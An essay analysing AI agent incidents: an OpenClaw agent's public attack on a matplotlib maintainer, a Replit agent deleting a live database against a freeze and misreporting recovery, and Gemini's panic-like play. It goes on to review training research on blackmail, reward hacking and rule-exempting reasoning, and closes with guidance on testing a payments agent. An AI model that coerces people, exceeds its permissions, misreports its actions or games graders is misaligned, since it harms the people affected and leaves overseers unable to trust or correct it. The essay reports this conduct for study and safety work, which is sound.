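In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun offered a small change to Matplotlib, a popular, volunteer-maintained Python library for drawing charts. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use a computer and its own online accounts with little supervision. The account was ten days old, according to *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident* (Longterm Wiki, 2026).

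The change swapped a function that combines arrays of numbers for a faster equivalent. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post dated 10 February on its own blog, the agent said it had first replaced the function mechanically in 52 places across 20 files, and that the automatic checks failed because the replacement did not suit every kind of array. It cut the change to nine replacements in four files, wrote that "Mechanical replacements are dangerous" and said it would wait for a review.

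Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request because the task was for human contributors. He explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code. In a follow-up that the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, he adds that he had found the optimisation himself and had spent longer describing and benchmarking it than the change would have taken. He did this so that a new programmer could learn from making the change. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth having.

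The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. It had searched his earlier contributions and called him a hypocrite because matplotlib had accepted his 25% speed-up but not the agent's 36% one. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent then linked to the attack from the closed request and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), has a section headed "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among the lessons learned. The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

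### Whether anyone told it to

The operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a "social experiment". In the statement, which Shambaugh quotes in another post in the AI Incident Database, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. Day to day, the operator supervised it with short messages such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator denies ordering the post or reading it beforehand. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not".

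Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. Data in The Shamblog show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent the software an instruction during that time.

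An instruction would probably have been enough to produce Rathbun's attack. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers posed as an agent's owner, invented an emergency and told the agent to spread defamatory claims about a named person. The agent emailed its full mailing list and tried to post the claims on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Rathbun could also have been a person. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as AIs on Moltbook. Shambaugh's ranking of the possibilities still seems right, because the attack and the apology don't look like the work of someone set on trolling, but his percentages are one informed person's judgement.

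### How much the personality file explains

OpenClaw adds a personality file called SOUL.md to the agent's instructions at the start of each session. The version the operator published called the agent "a scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. Under "The Only Real Rule", it told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and added that "everything else is fair game."

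Much of the blunt wording is standard. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* also tells agents to have opinions, and its guide to writing these files recommends the line "call out bad ideas early". *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an unrelated study, gave a curious, exploratory agent almost the same lines about hedging and swearing.

The template tells agents to be careful with emails, tweets and anything public, and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Rathbun's file leaves out both instructions. That omission may matter more than the swearing, because the instructions cover acts like an unrequested public attack. But restoring them might not have prevented the attack, because the operator had also told the agent not to ask.

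*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that gives some idea of how strongly such files affect an agent. Thirteen OpenClaw agents ran on Moltbook for a week. With the default personality file, an agent used about 11 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences. With a contrarian file, the same model used about 33. Four other models with the default file used between 14 and 20. Changing the file therefore affected tone more than changing the model did. However, each condition had only one agent, the count included ordinary uses of "but" and "however", and the researchers measured style, not harm.

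The file can't be the whole explanation, because the agent didn't follow all of it. The file contained the lines "Brevity is mandatory" and "Charm over cruelty", but the agent wrote 1,100 hostile words. The file also didn't mention searching a critic's record, claiming discrimination or accusing anyone of insecurity. Those are all familiar human behaviours. A commenter on Hacker News described flame posts against maintainers who reject a contribution as a "time-honored tradition" in open source. The attack also contained the stock phrase "Let that sink in".

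The agent's response to a different rejection the previous day also suggests a learned script. It wrote a calm post about array shapes and blamed itself after an automatic check rejected the code, but wrote a tirade after a person rejected the code because it came from an AI agent. Exclusion by a named person is a strong cue for grievance, whereas a failed check gives a contributor nobody to resent. But this is only one comparison, and other things may have changed between the two posts, including the model, since the operator switched between models from several providers.

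Other explanations also fit. Anthropic describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, which would make it a means to an end. The agent's log gives this some support, since the agent planned to watch whether he responded and to consider appealing to the other maintainers. But people who write such posts also want the decision reversed, so that goal could be part of a learned script. Another commenter on Hacker News argued that post-training teaches models to call out hypocrisy and discrimination, and that the agent's real mistake was to misunderstand why Shambaugh had closed the request. If so, the agent might have behaved well if he had explained that the task was a learning exercise.

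The origin of the file is also uncertain. It ends with a note to the agent that the file is "yours to evolve", and the operator says they cannot tell when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared or changed. They suspect the lines were introduced after the agent spent time on Moltbook. The misspelling "ammendment" suggests that a person wrote the free-speech line, but the agent could have written "Don't stand down" itself. In that case, the line would be a product of the agent's combative tendency as well as a cause of the attack. The agent published a nearly matching copy of the file, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could post to the same blog.

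The file probably made a confrontation more likely and explains much of the tone, but the agent's actions came mostly from patterns the model already had.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune reports that the project was under a freeze on changes and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

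The deletion and the confession need separate explanations. The confession closely resembles what a mortified junior engineer would write after deleting a company's data. The deletion resembles a human pattern only if the agent panicked, and the only published evidence that it did is its own statement.

The deletion could have a more ordinary explanation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had been working in development when it deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on. The company then began separating development from production automatically. If the agent received empty results, it might also have concluded that the database was empty and that resetting it would do no harm. Neither possibility explains why the agent ignored the freeze, but models ignore instructions in many situations that have nothing to do with panic.

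### Why "I panicked" is weak evidence

When the agent explained its actions, its input already contained the commands, the damage and a demand for an explanation. The model had to write the Assistant's next turn, and people in that position often say they panicked, because this admits fault while denying bad intent. A model could write the same sentence from the transcript alone, whatever had happened inside it when it ran the command. A different model might well give the same explanation if it were given the transcript as its own.

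The model's answer can draw on internal activity from earlier in the same context, but ordinary post-training gives the model little reason to use that information accurately. A person who rates apologies can tell whether an explanation sounds plausible and contrite, but not whether it is true.

The Replit agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, and he then recovered the data. This error gives more reason to doubt the agent's statement about panic, which Lemkin had no way to check.

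Pleasant emotion vectors tended to precede destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview, so an agent that apologises for panicking after deleting a database could have been in something closer to a relaxed state when it deleted it.

Rathbun's accounts of itself have the same weakness. *Two Hours of War* omits the 52 mechanical replacements and the failed checks. The agent wrote that it had verified the change with a script and found three safe places to make it. It may have revised the code again, but this version also fits a story about good work being unfairly rejected. In a later comment that Shambaugh quotes, it said that "MJ" had deployed it, although MJ is its own name. It wrote about its personality file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

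An agent's statement about its state can still be useful if it predicts something. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* gives the example of an agent that complains that it hates working on cryptocurrency sites. If the agent is then more likely to choose a different kind of site when its owner offers a choice, the owner has learned something about the agent from the complaint. For the Replit agent, researchers would check whether runs that end in a confession of panic already differed before the confession, for instance in how quickly the agent issued commands after an empty result. If they looked at later behaviour instead, they would first have to delete the confession from the model's input, because a model that reads that it panics easily may then act that way.

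### Gemini's panic in Pokémon

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes a case with better-timed evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing a Pokémon game, in which the player leads a team of creatures through caves and battles. When the team was low on health or on the points it needs to use its moves, the model repeatedly wrote in its thoughts that it must immediately heal the team or escape from the dungeon. Google calls this "Agent Panic" and writes that the model seemed to "simulate" panic.

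While this lasted, the model also appeared to reason less well. In some stretches it did not use its pathfinder at all, though this route-finding tool, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could solve one difficult maze in a single attempt. Healing a weak team is sensible play, so the urgency alone is little evidence of panic-like behaviour. But a player trying to leave a cave has good reason to use a route-finder, so failing to use it looks more like a person panicking than a planner responding to danger.

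The Gemini case is stronger evidence than the Replit confession for a link between a cue and a way of behaving. Gemini's thoughts appeared during the bad play rather than afterwards, nobody had asked it to explain itself, and Google describes the pattern as recurring in various situations. If the model was imitating someone in a panic, it may have imitated the poor judgement too.

The evidence is only a correlation. Google describes the decline as "qualitatively observable" but gives no count of pathfinder calls at high and low health. The model's team is also likely to be weak in the hardest parts of the game, where the model would play worse anyway. Repetition could also explain the decline without anything like panic, because a model tends to continue patterns in its input, and many pages about healing could have reduced the influence of the tool's instructions.

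### What would settle the cause

The records would have to include everything the model received just before the act: the system prompt, personality and memory files, messages from the operator, and tool results. They should identify the exact model behind each call and preserve every earlier version of any file the agent could edit. In the Rathbun case, the public has the agent's GitHub activity, its blog, and a personality file that outsiders cannot authenticate. Nobody has publicly identified the model that wrote the attack, so outsiders cannot rerun the case properly.

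With complete records, an investigator could restore the agent to the moment before the act and let it continue many times, but a rare behaviour might not recur. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent attacks a maintainer after one rejection in 1,000. Across 1,000 rejections, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An investigator who reran a single rejection 100 times would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no attack. Failing to reproduce an incident therefore doesn't show that a person directed it.

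Someone with access to the model's probabilities could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing how likely the recorded action was with and without a suspected cue:

**Δ = ln P(action | full input) − ln P(action | input without the cue)**

If removing "Don't stand down" lowered the probability of an attack from 2% to 0.1%, Δ would be ln 20, or about 3. This measure works best for a short command, such as the one that deleted the database. A long post could have been worded in many other ways, so the probability of its exact wording is a poor guide to the probability of an attack.

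Reruns become more informative when the investigator changes one feature on which the explanations disagree. These are some possible tests:

| Case | Change | Result that favours a script | Result that favours another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathbun | State that no complaint can reopen the request | Attacks continue | Attacks stop, as a means-end account predicts |
| Rathbun | Restore the default personality file | Attacks become rarer but keep the same form | Attacks disappear, which points to the file |
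| Replit | Keep the empty results, but state that the database contains live records | Deletions continue | Deletions stop, which points to a mistaken belief |
| Gemini | Restore the team's health, but fill the input with equally repetitive text about something harmless | The model uses the pathfinder again | The model still forgets it, which points to repetition |

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) shows one way to separate the effects of an agent's persona from those of its memory. The researchers put an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona into a simulated community, then swapped its memories with those of an ordinary agent, leaving both personas unchanged. Both altered agents scored between the two originals on personality tests, so persona and memory each had an effect. A similar swap could separate the effect of Rathbun's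 personality file from that of whatever it had picked up on Moltbook, though the outcome to measure would be attacks rather than test scores.

To find out where the model learned the pattern, the developer would have to give the same situation to the base model and to versions saved during post-training, since none of these changes to the input would show it. If the base model wrote the tirade when the rejected contributor was a human character in a story, and post-training had not made it more common, pretraining would be the likely source. If the tirade appeared only after post-training, a trained habit of calling out unfairness, which the commenter blamed, would be the better explanation.

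## Training that carries over to untrained situations

A developer who traces an agent's misconduct to pretraining will want to train it away. Further training might suppress the misconduct only in situations like the training examples, or it might also change what the model does in situations that no example covered. Scores on a test that resembles the examples would improve in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate was hard to interpret for this reason. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that would improve the test results without resembling the tests.

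### Declining a temptation, with and without reasons

The team first trained on data that resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats has a rival, and staff emails suggest sabotaging it. The team collected responses to these scenarios, had another model discard any in which the assistant took the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Average misconduct across three honeypot evaluations (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used to score ordinary chat replies was even less effective, probably because that model was inaccurate at scoring conduct in such situations.

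The researchers then kept the type of scenario and changed the responses. They generated the new responses with an added instruction in the system prompt, then removed it before training so that the model would learn to respond that way without the instruction. The most effective instruction told the assistant to be open, to object loudly to unjust rules and to leave final decisions to humans. The resulting responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

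| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declined temptations, filtered by action only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Declined temptations with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Advice to people facing dilemmas

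In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. One example, which Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, involves a security architect for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, but attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number, says the decision belongs to the people who run the grid, and asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. It also suggests ways to speed up approval, such as authorising plans in advance for particular attacks.

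Three million tokens of advice conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated alignment assessment. That score is better evidence of a general change than the honeypot results.

Claude produced the data in six steps:

1. It divided the constitution into sections that different conversations could address.
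2. It invented a difficult problem for a user, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. It drafted the user's message.
4. It reviewed and rewrote the message.
5. It answered, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. It reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

Leaving out the fourth step gave a misconduct rate of 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the last step raised the rate to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

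The advice data resembled the tests more closely than its format suggests. The researchers generated it by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. The users in the data could typically reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model faces the same choice in a honeypot. So the experiment shows that good judgement about other people's temptations can carry over to the model's own conduct with tools. It doesn't show that the same data would help with an unrelated failing, such as carelessness with a database.

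### Reasons or better data?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their results show that selecting examples by action is not enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar result with harmful data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written transcripts of bad conduct with tools made the model leak information more often in simulated offices. Removing the harmful actions from the transcripts barely reduced the effect.

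It is less certain that reasons made the difference, because the better responses differed from the others in several ways. The instruction behind the 3% result specified the assistant's values and also prompted it to discuss them. Responses written without an instruction could contain reasons too. In the fishing-boat example, the model refuses because sabotage "would compromise my integrity". The advice that produced the 19% result came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so it probably contained plenty of reasoning before the final rewrite. That rewrite may have helped by making the advice wiser, more thorough or more consistent. Dataset size does not explain the differences, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset.

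A cleaner test would keep the writer, the decisions and the care taken over each answer the same, and vary only the explanation. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came close with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. One gave no reasons, and another said the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. Its reason for avoiding harm was that "America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI".

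The models learned these justifications and cited them when asked about their choices, but the justifications had little effect on their behaviour. In a version of the 2025 blackmail evaluation, the models with bare or assigned rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the model with the American justification took them about as often as the original.

This counts against the idea that any reason will do, but it is a weak test of good reasons. National advantage is an odd reason to avoid harm, and it doesn't apply to harm that nobody would discover. Khursheed and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) in which explaining the values behind rules did help, by making models less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it.

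The best replication from another company also suggests that quality matters. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on single exchanges in which the model gives difficult advice. The model improved on all four alignment tests, two of which required it to act with tools. Training on advice therefore carried over to agentic work in at least one model outside the Claude family. The team did not compare training on reasons with training on bare actions, but like Anthropic it found that critique and rewriting seemed to be the most important stage. It recommends that developers on a budget use their best model for that stage.

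Google DeepMind also found that training on a dataset can produce unwanted behaviour even when every example looks sensible. Many early examples showed the model asking for clarification when a request was vague. After training, the model asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". In other runs, the synthetic data contained no tool calls, so the model became worse at using tools. A model that can't use tools may invent an excuse for not using them, and an evaluation can wrongly count this as a principled refusal.

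### Documents about the constitution

Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as the final authority on its vision for Claude and wants all other training to be consistent with it. Kutasov and colleagues thought that if advice worked by teaching principles, a model might learn them more directly from documents about the constitution. They had Claude write such documents, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and trained base models on them before a small amount of ordinary chat training.

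Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some fiction, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the documents. In these stories, AI characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes their thoughts. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but they lowered misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best mixture of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is a large improvement for text so unlike the test, but a model with that rate still needs other training.

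The document format seems to help models learn facts. When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the same material as chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude replies, the models recalled the constitution less accurately and invented more. They suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas the chat version might teach them that the Assistant makes things up when asked about its values. On open-ended questions about how the model would behave, training on documents had only a slight advantage.

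A model can describe principles without reliably following them. Google DeepMind's early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, and the team spent many weeks on document training before it got good results. Baines and colleagues tested this in their invented world of ship dispatchers. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents covering all seven rules of the charter, then gave it examples of only five. The model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing a dispatcher applying them.

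In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then defended this view, even in debate. But when reinforcement learning taught it to reward hack, it became broadly misaligned, more so than a model that had not been trained on the documents. This suggests that it still associated reward hacking with bad character. Inoculation prompting, which put much the same message in the training prompts, did prevent the misalignment.

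In a further experiment, training on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did make the model adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones. That would make scripts harder to remove, because the pretraining text already links threatened AIs with resistance. However, blackmail fell after training on the constitution documents and stories, so documents can weaken such a link, though perhaps only partly.

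### More varied safety training

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a much simpler change. They took chat exercises from harmlessness training and added definitions of tools that the model never needed, along with longer and more varied system prompts, but kept the users' requests the same. Including these exercises in reinforcement learning made honeypot results improve faster, by a small but statistically significant amount.

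The presence of tools may have cued the model to behave as if its chat training no longer applied. If so, training examples that include unused tools would weaken that cue. But the researchers changed the system prompts at the same time, and some of the new prompts described circumstances in which helping with a harmful request might seem acceptable. The experiment is therefore better evidence for varying the training examples in general than for adding tools.

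Good behaviour can also spread from a narrow range of examples, as malice does in emergent misalignment. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), fine-tuning on examples about harassment and illegal activity also made models safer in categories removed from the training data.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They added a small share of realistic conversations to an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture and rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, the model did better than a baseline trained with the same amount of compute. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. The training used no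 synthetic documents, so developers can apparently get broad improvements by rewarding good conduct directly.

### Whether the improvement survives later training

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of safety training last through the next stage of training. They prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku, one with generic fine-tuning and three also trained on the constitution documents, then put all four through reinforcement learning. In their shorter account, they report that the versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others. However, the reinforcement learning used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged.

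The result was different when later training included no safety training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model. The researchers trained it on 340 million tokens of documents by Tice and colleagues about well-behaved AIs, then gave it reasoning training in mathematics and coding. The model did better on questions resembling the documents, but its average score in agentic tests was not significantly different from that of a model trained without such documents.

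On most of the chat tests, a third model, trained on documents about misbehaving AIs, did about as well as the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent, or made the models better at recognising tests. However, the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better in a blackmail scenario. The experiment does not contradict Anthropic's result, because its documents described AIs making choices rather than a constitution and the reasons for it. But it does show that improvements from training on documents can fade during ordinary reasoning training.

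Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for breaking the rules they had learned, using harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, up from 8% at the start. The models trained on a constitution had reached 60% by then, and they had roughly caught up with the original by step 120. When the researchers also rewarded them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

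The constitution also changed how the models justified their answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. In one case, the model's reason was that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". A model taught to reason about its rules can therefore use that skill to find exemptions if later rewards favour breaking them.

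Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in exercises that encourage it. Most of their experiments used Sonnet-sized or Haiku-sized models. Anthropic applied the methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but it improved other parts of training at the same time, so those models' better behaviour can't be credited to these methods alone.

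Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because the model had trained on similar scenarios and often recognised the test. Opus 4.5's score is more informative because that model had not trained on such scenarios. But the evaluation covers only a narrow set of situations. After this progress, researchers looked for failures in other simulated deployments, and Anthropic reports that they found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling transcripts and coaching a person to act for them.

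### Values from the start of pretraining

The methods described so far begin after most or all of pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to build the Assistant's character from the first token. They selected about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, half of them harmful and half harmless by volume. At a random point in each document, they inserted a comment, 53 tokens long on average, in which an assistant reacts in the first person to the preceding text and cites articles of a written constitution. Each comment begins with a special marker that later introduces the Assistant's turns in chat. Post-training can then attach the Assistant to a character the model has already learned, which the researchers call persona binding.

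The models compared each had 3 billion parameters and received identical post-training. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in the final stage of pretraining, and others not at all. The models trained on the comments throughout followed the constitution best. They also chose the harmful option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that the results of a trial for a life-saving drug are fabricated, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. Adding the comments only in the final stage made the model resist jailbreaks but did not improve its choices in such dilemmas.

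In these dilemmas, training on the comments from the start instead of only at the end improved results by about 4 percentage points for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for the larger one. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes give little basis for predicting the effect in a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

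The improvement in the dilemmas appeared only when the example answers in post-training expressed the same character as the comments, not when the researchers used the original answers from existing chat datasets. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had read comments from the start still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while the ordinary model never did. This is direct evidence that the Assistant can pick up a principle that appeared only in pretraining.

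The comments also had to be in the character's own voice. In experiments with the smaller model, adding comments written in the third person hardly improved how well it followed the constitution. Baines and colleagues similarly found that showing someone apply a rule worked better than describing it.

Further training weakened the effects. After the researchers trained the finished models on chemistry, the success rate of one set of jailbreak attempts rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. All the models did worse on the dilemmas than before, but those trained on comments from the start still did best.

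Minder and colleagues tested only one kind of post-training on small models, which is too little to support their conclusion that post-training can't instil values a model did not learn in pretraining. Their models were also too weak for agentic tests, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to listed answers. They have not tested whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning, after which the effects of OpenAI's documents had largely faded.

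## Vetting a deployment before and during use

A firm that buys access to a commercial model can rarely retrain it in the ways that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tried, but the firm can choose the model, write the instructions, decide which tools to connect and test the result. Testing matters even when the developer's own safety report looks good, because a model's conduct in one setting is a poor guide to its conduct in another. In the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the founder's financial records in 20 runs, but it interfered with the training job in 11 of 20. Grok 4.3 altered the records in 19 runs and interfered with the training job in three.

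The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also points out that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the 2025 blackmail study, advised caution about roles that combine sensitive information with little human oversight, although Anthropic had seen no such misconduct in real deployments at the time. An agent that handles a company's supplier email and payments could easily end up in such a role.

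### A payments agent and its cues

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to read suppliers' emails, match invoices to orders, answer queries and pay what is due. The agent can search the accounts mailbox, send email, edit supplier records and make bank transfers. In the system prompt, the manufacturer tells it to keep costs down and suppliers satisfied.

The firm first has to decide what counts as a failure. Its list might include paying without the required approval, changing a supplier's bank details without checking them, splitting a payment to stay under a limit, hiding a mistake and threatening anyone. The firm can then look for ways the job resembles situations in which people, real or fictional, do these things.

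| Possible cue | How the payments agent might meet it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened replacement | An email says that another system will take over the accounts on Monday | Experimental: enough by itself to produce harmful behaviour in some models in the 2025 blackmail study |
| Conflict with the assigned goal | The firm decides to pay loyal suppliers late | Experimental: the same study |
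| A new name | The firm calls the agent "Percy" | Experimental, but for one model in one sabotage task, by Kutasov and colleagues |
| No legitimate way to stop or escalate | The agent must either pay or reject every invoice | Experimental, but in a grading task, by Lynch and colleagues |
| Repeated failure | The bank rejects the same transfer nine times | Indirect: in coding tasks, a desperation vector rose after each failure, and adding desperation increased cheating |
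| An impossible deadline | A payment is due at five o'clock and the only approver is on leave | Mostly conjecture: an emergency framing increased rule-breaking in one older model and reduced it in another |
| Damaging private information | A forwarded thread shows that a supplier's director is hiding a debt | Conjecture as a cue by itself: almost no model used such information in 2025 without some other pressure |

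Only the experiment with the emergency framing involved payments, so even the well-supported cues are only good candidates for this job. Several of them also occur in ordinary office work. A firm can keep its agent's old name, but it can't guarantee that transfers will never fail or that suppliers will never forward the wrong thread.

Some failures that look like behaviour learned from human writing will have other causes. If a supplier's email demands payment within the hour, an agent may pay because it mistakes the demand for an instruction from the firm. A person might also pay, under pressure, but the remedy for the agent would be to stop it from treating incoming email as instructions. A test should therefore include a calm email that makes the same demand, to show whether the urgency made a difference.

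### Changing one cue at a time

The firm starts with an ordinary session. A packaging supplier has billed €18,400 for an order worth €16,900, the agent may pay up to €10,000 without approval, and the finance manager is available to answer questions. Each variant changes one thing. To test the effect of threatened replacement, the firm adds an email announcing the new system. It also adds an email of similar length about new office furniture to the ordinary session, because any difference might otherwise come from the extra message rather than the threat.

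Lynch and colleagues changed one sentence at a time in their grading experiment, and they note that such comparisons are cleaner with a single reply than with a long agentic task. In a long simulation, another model often plays the suppliers and coworkers, and its messages may differ from run to run. The firm can limit this variation by writing the incoming emails in advance, at least up to the agent's first important decision.

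Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 6 of 300 ordinary runs and in 27 of 300 runs with the threat of replacement. The rates are 2% and 9%. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. The result is 7 percentage points, give or take 3.6, so the cue almost certainly matters in this simulation. Much smaller tests are hard to interpret. If the firm did 20 runs of each version and saw two failures in total, both would fall in the version with the threat about 24% of the time even if the threat made no difference.

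Testing cues one at a time can also make a deployment look safer than it is. A firm that tested only the affair from the 2025 study would probably have concluded that private information was harmless. But testing all 128 possible combinations of seven cues, at 300 runs each, would take 38,400 runs. A tester can use fewer runs by starting with a session that contains every cue and, if the agent misbehaves, removing them one by one.

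The firm also has to read transcripts, because a count of outcomes may not show how the agent reached them. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who get the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. A payments agent could save the firm money by either method. Transcripts can also suggest whether the agent missed a problem or noticed it and went ahead anyway. Lynch and colleagues argue that these two failures need different safeguards.

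Nobody will read thousands of transcripts in full, so the firm will probably have another model sort them, and that model can make mistakes. In a further experiment, Lynch and colleagues had the AI auditor that ran their simulations finish by labelling whether the tested model had followed its instructions. When the auditor's prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train away a refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten. GPT-5.4 never did. When the researchers reversed the consequence, none of the three models gave a wrong label in 30 runs total.

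In one of the Opus 4.6 runs, the report described the refusal accurately and only the label was wrong, so a person who read the report would have caught the error. The firm should avoid telling the grading model what depends on its verdict, and should check some sessions marked as clean as well as those marked as failures.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

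(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% | about 14,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 100 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | about 1 |

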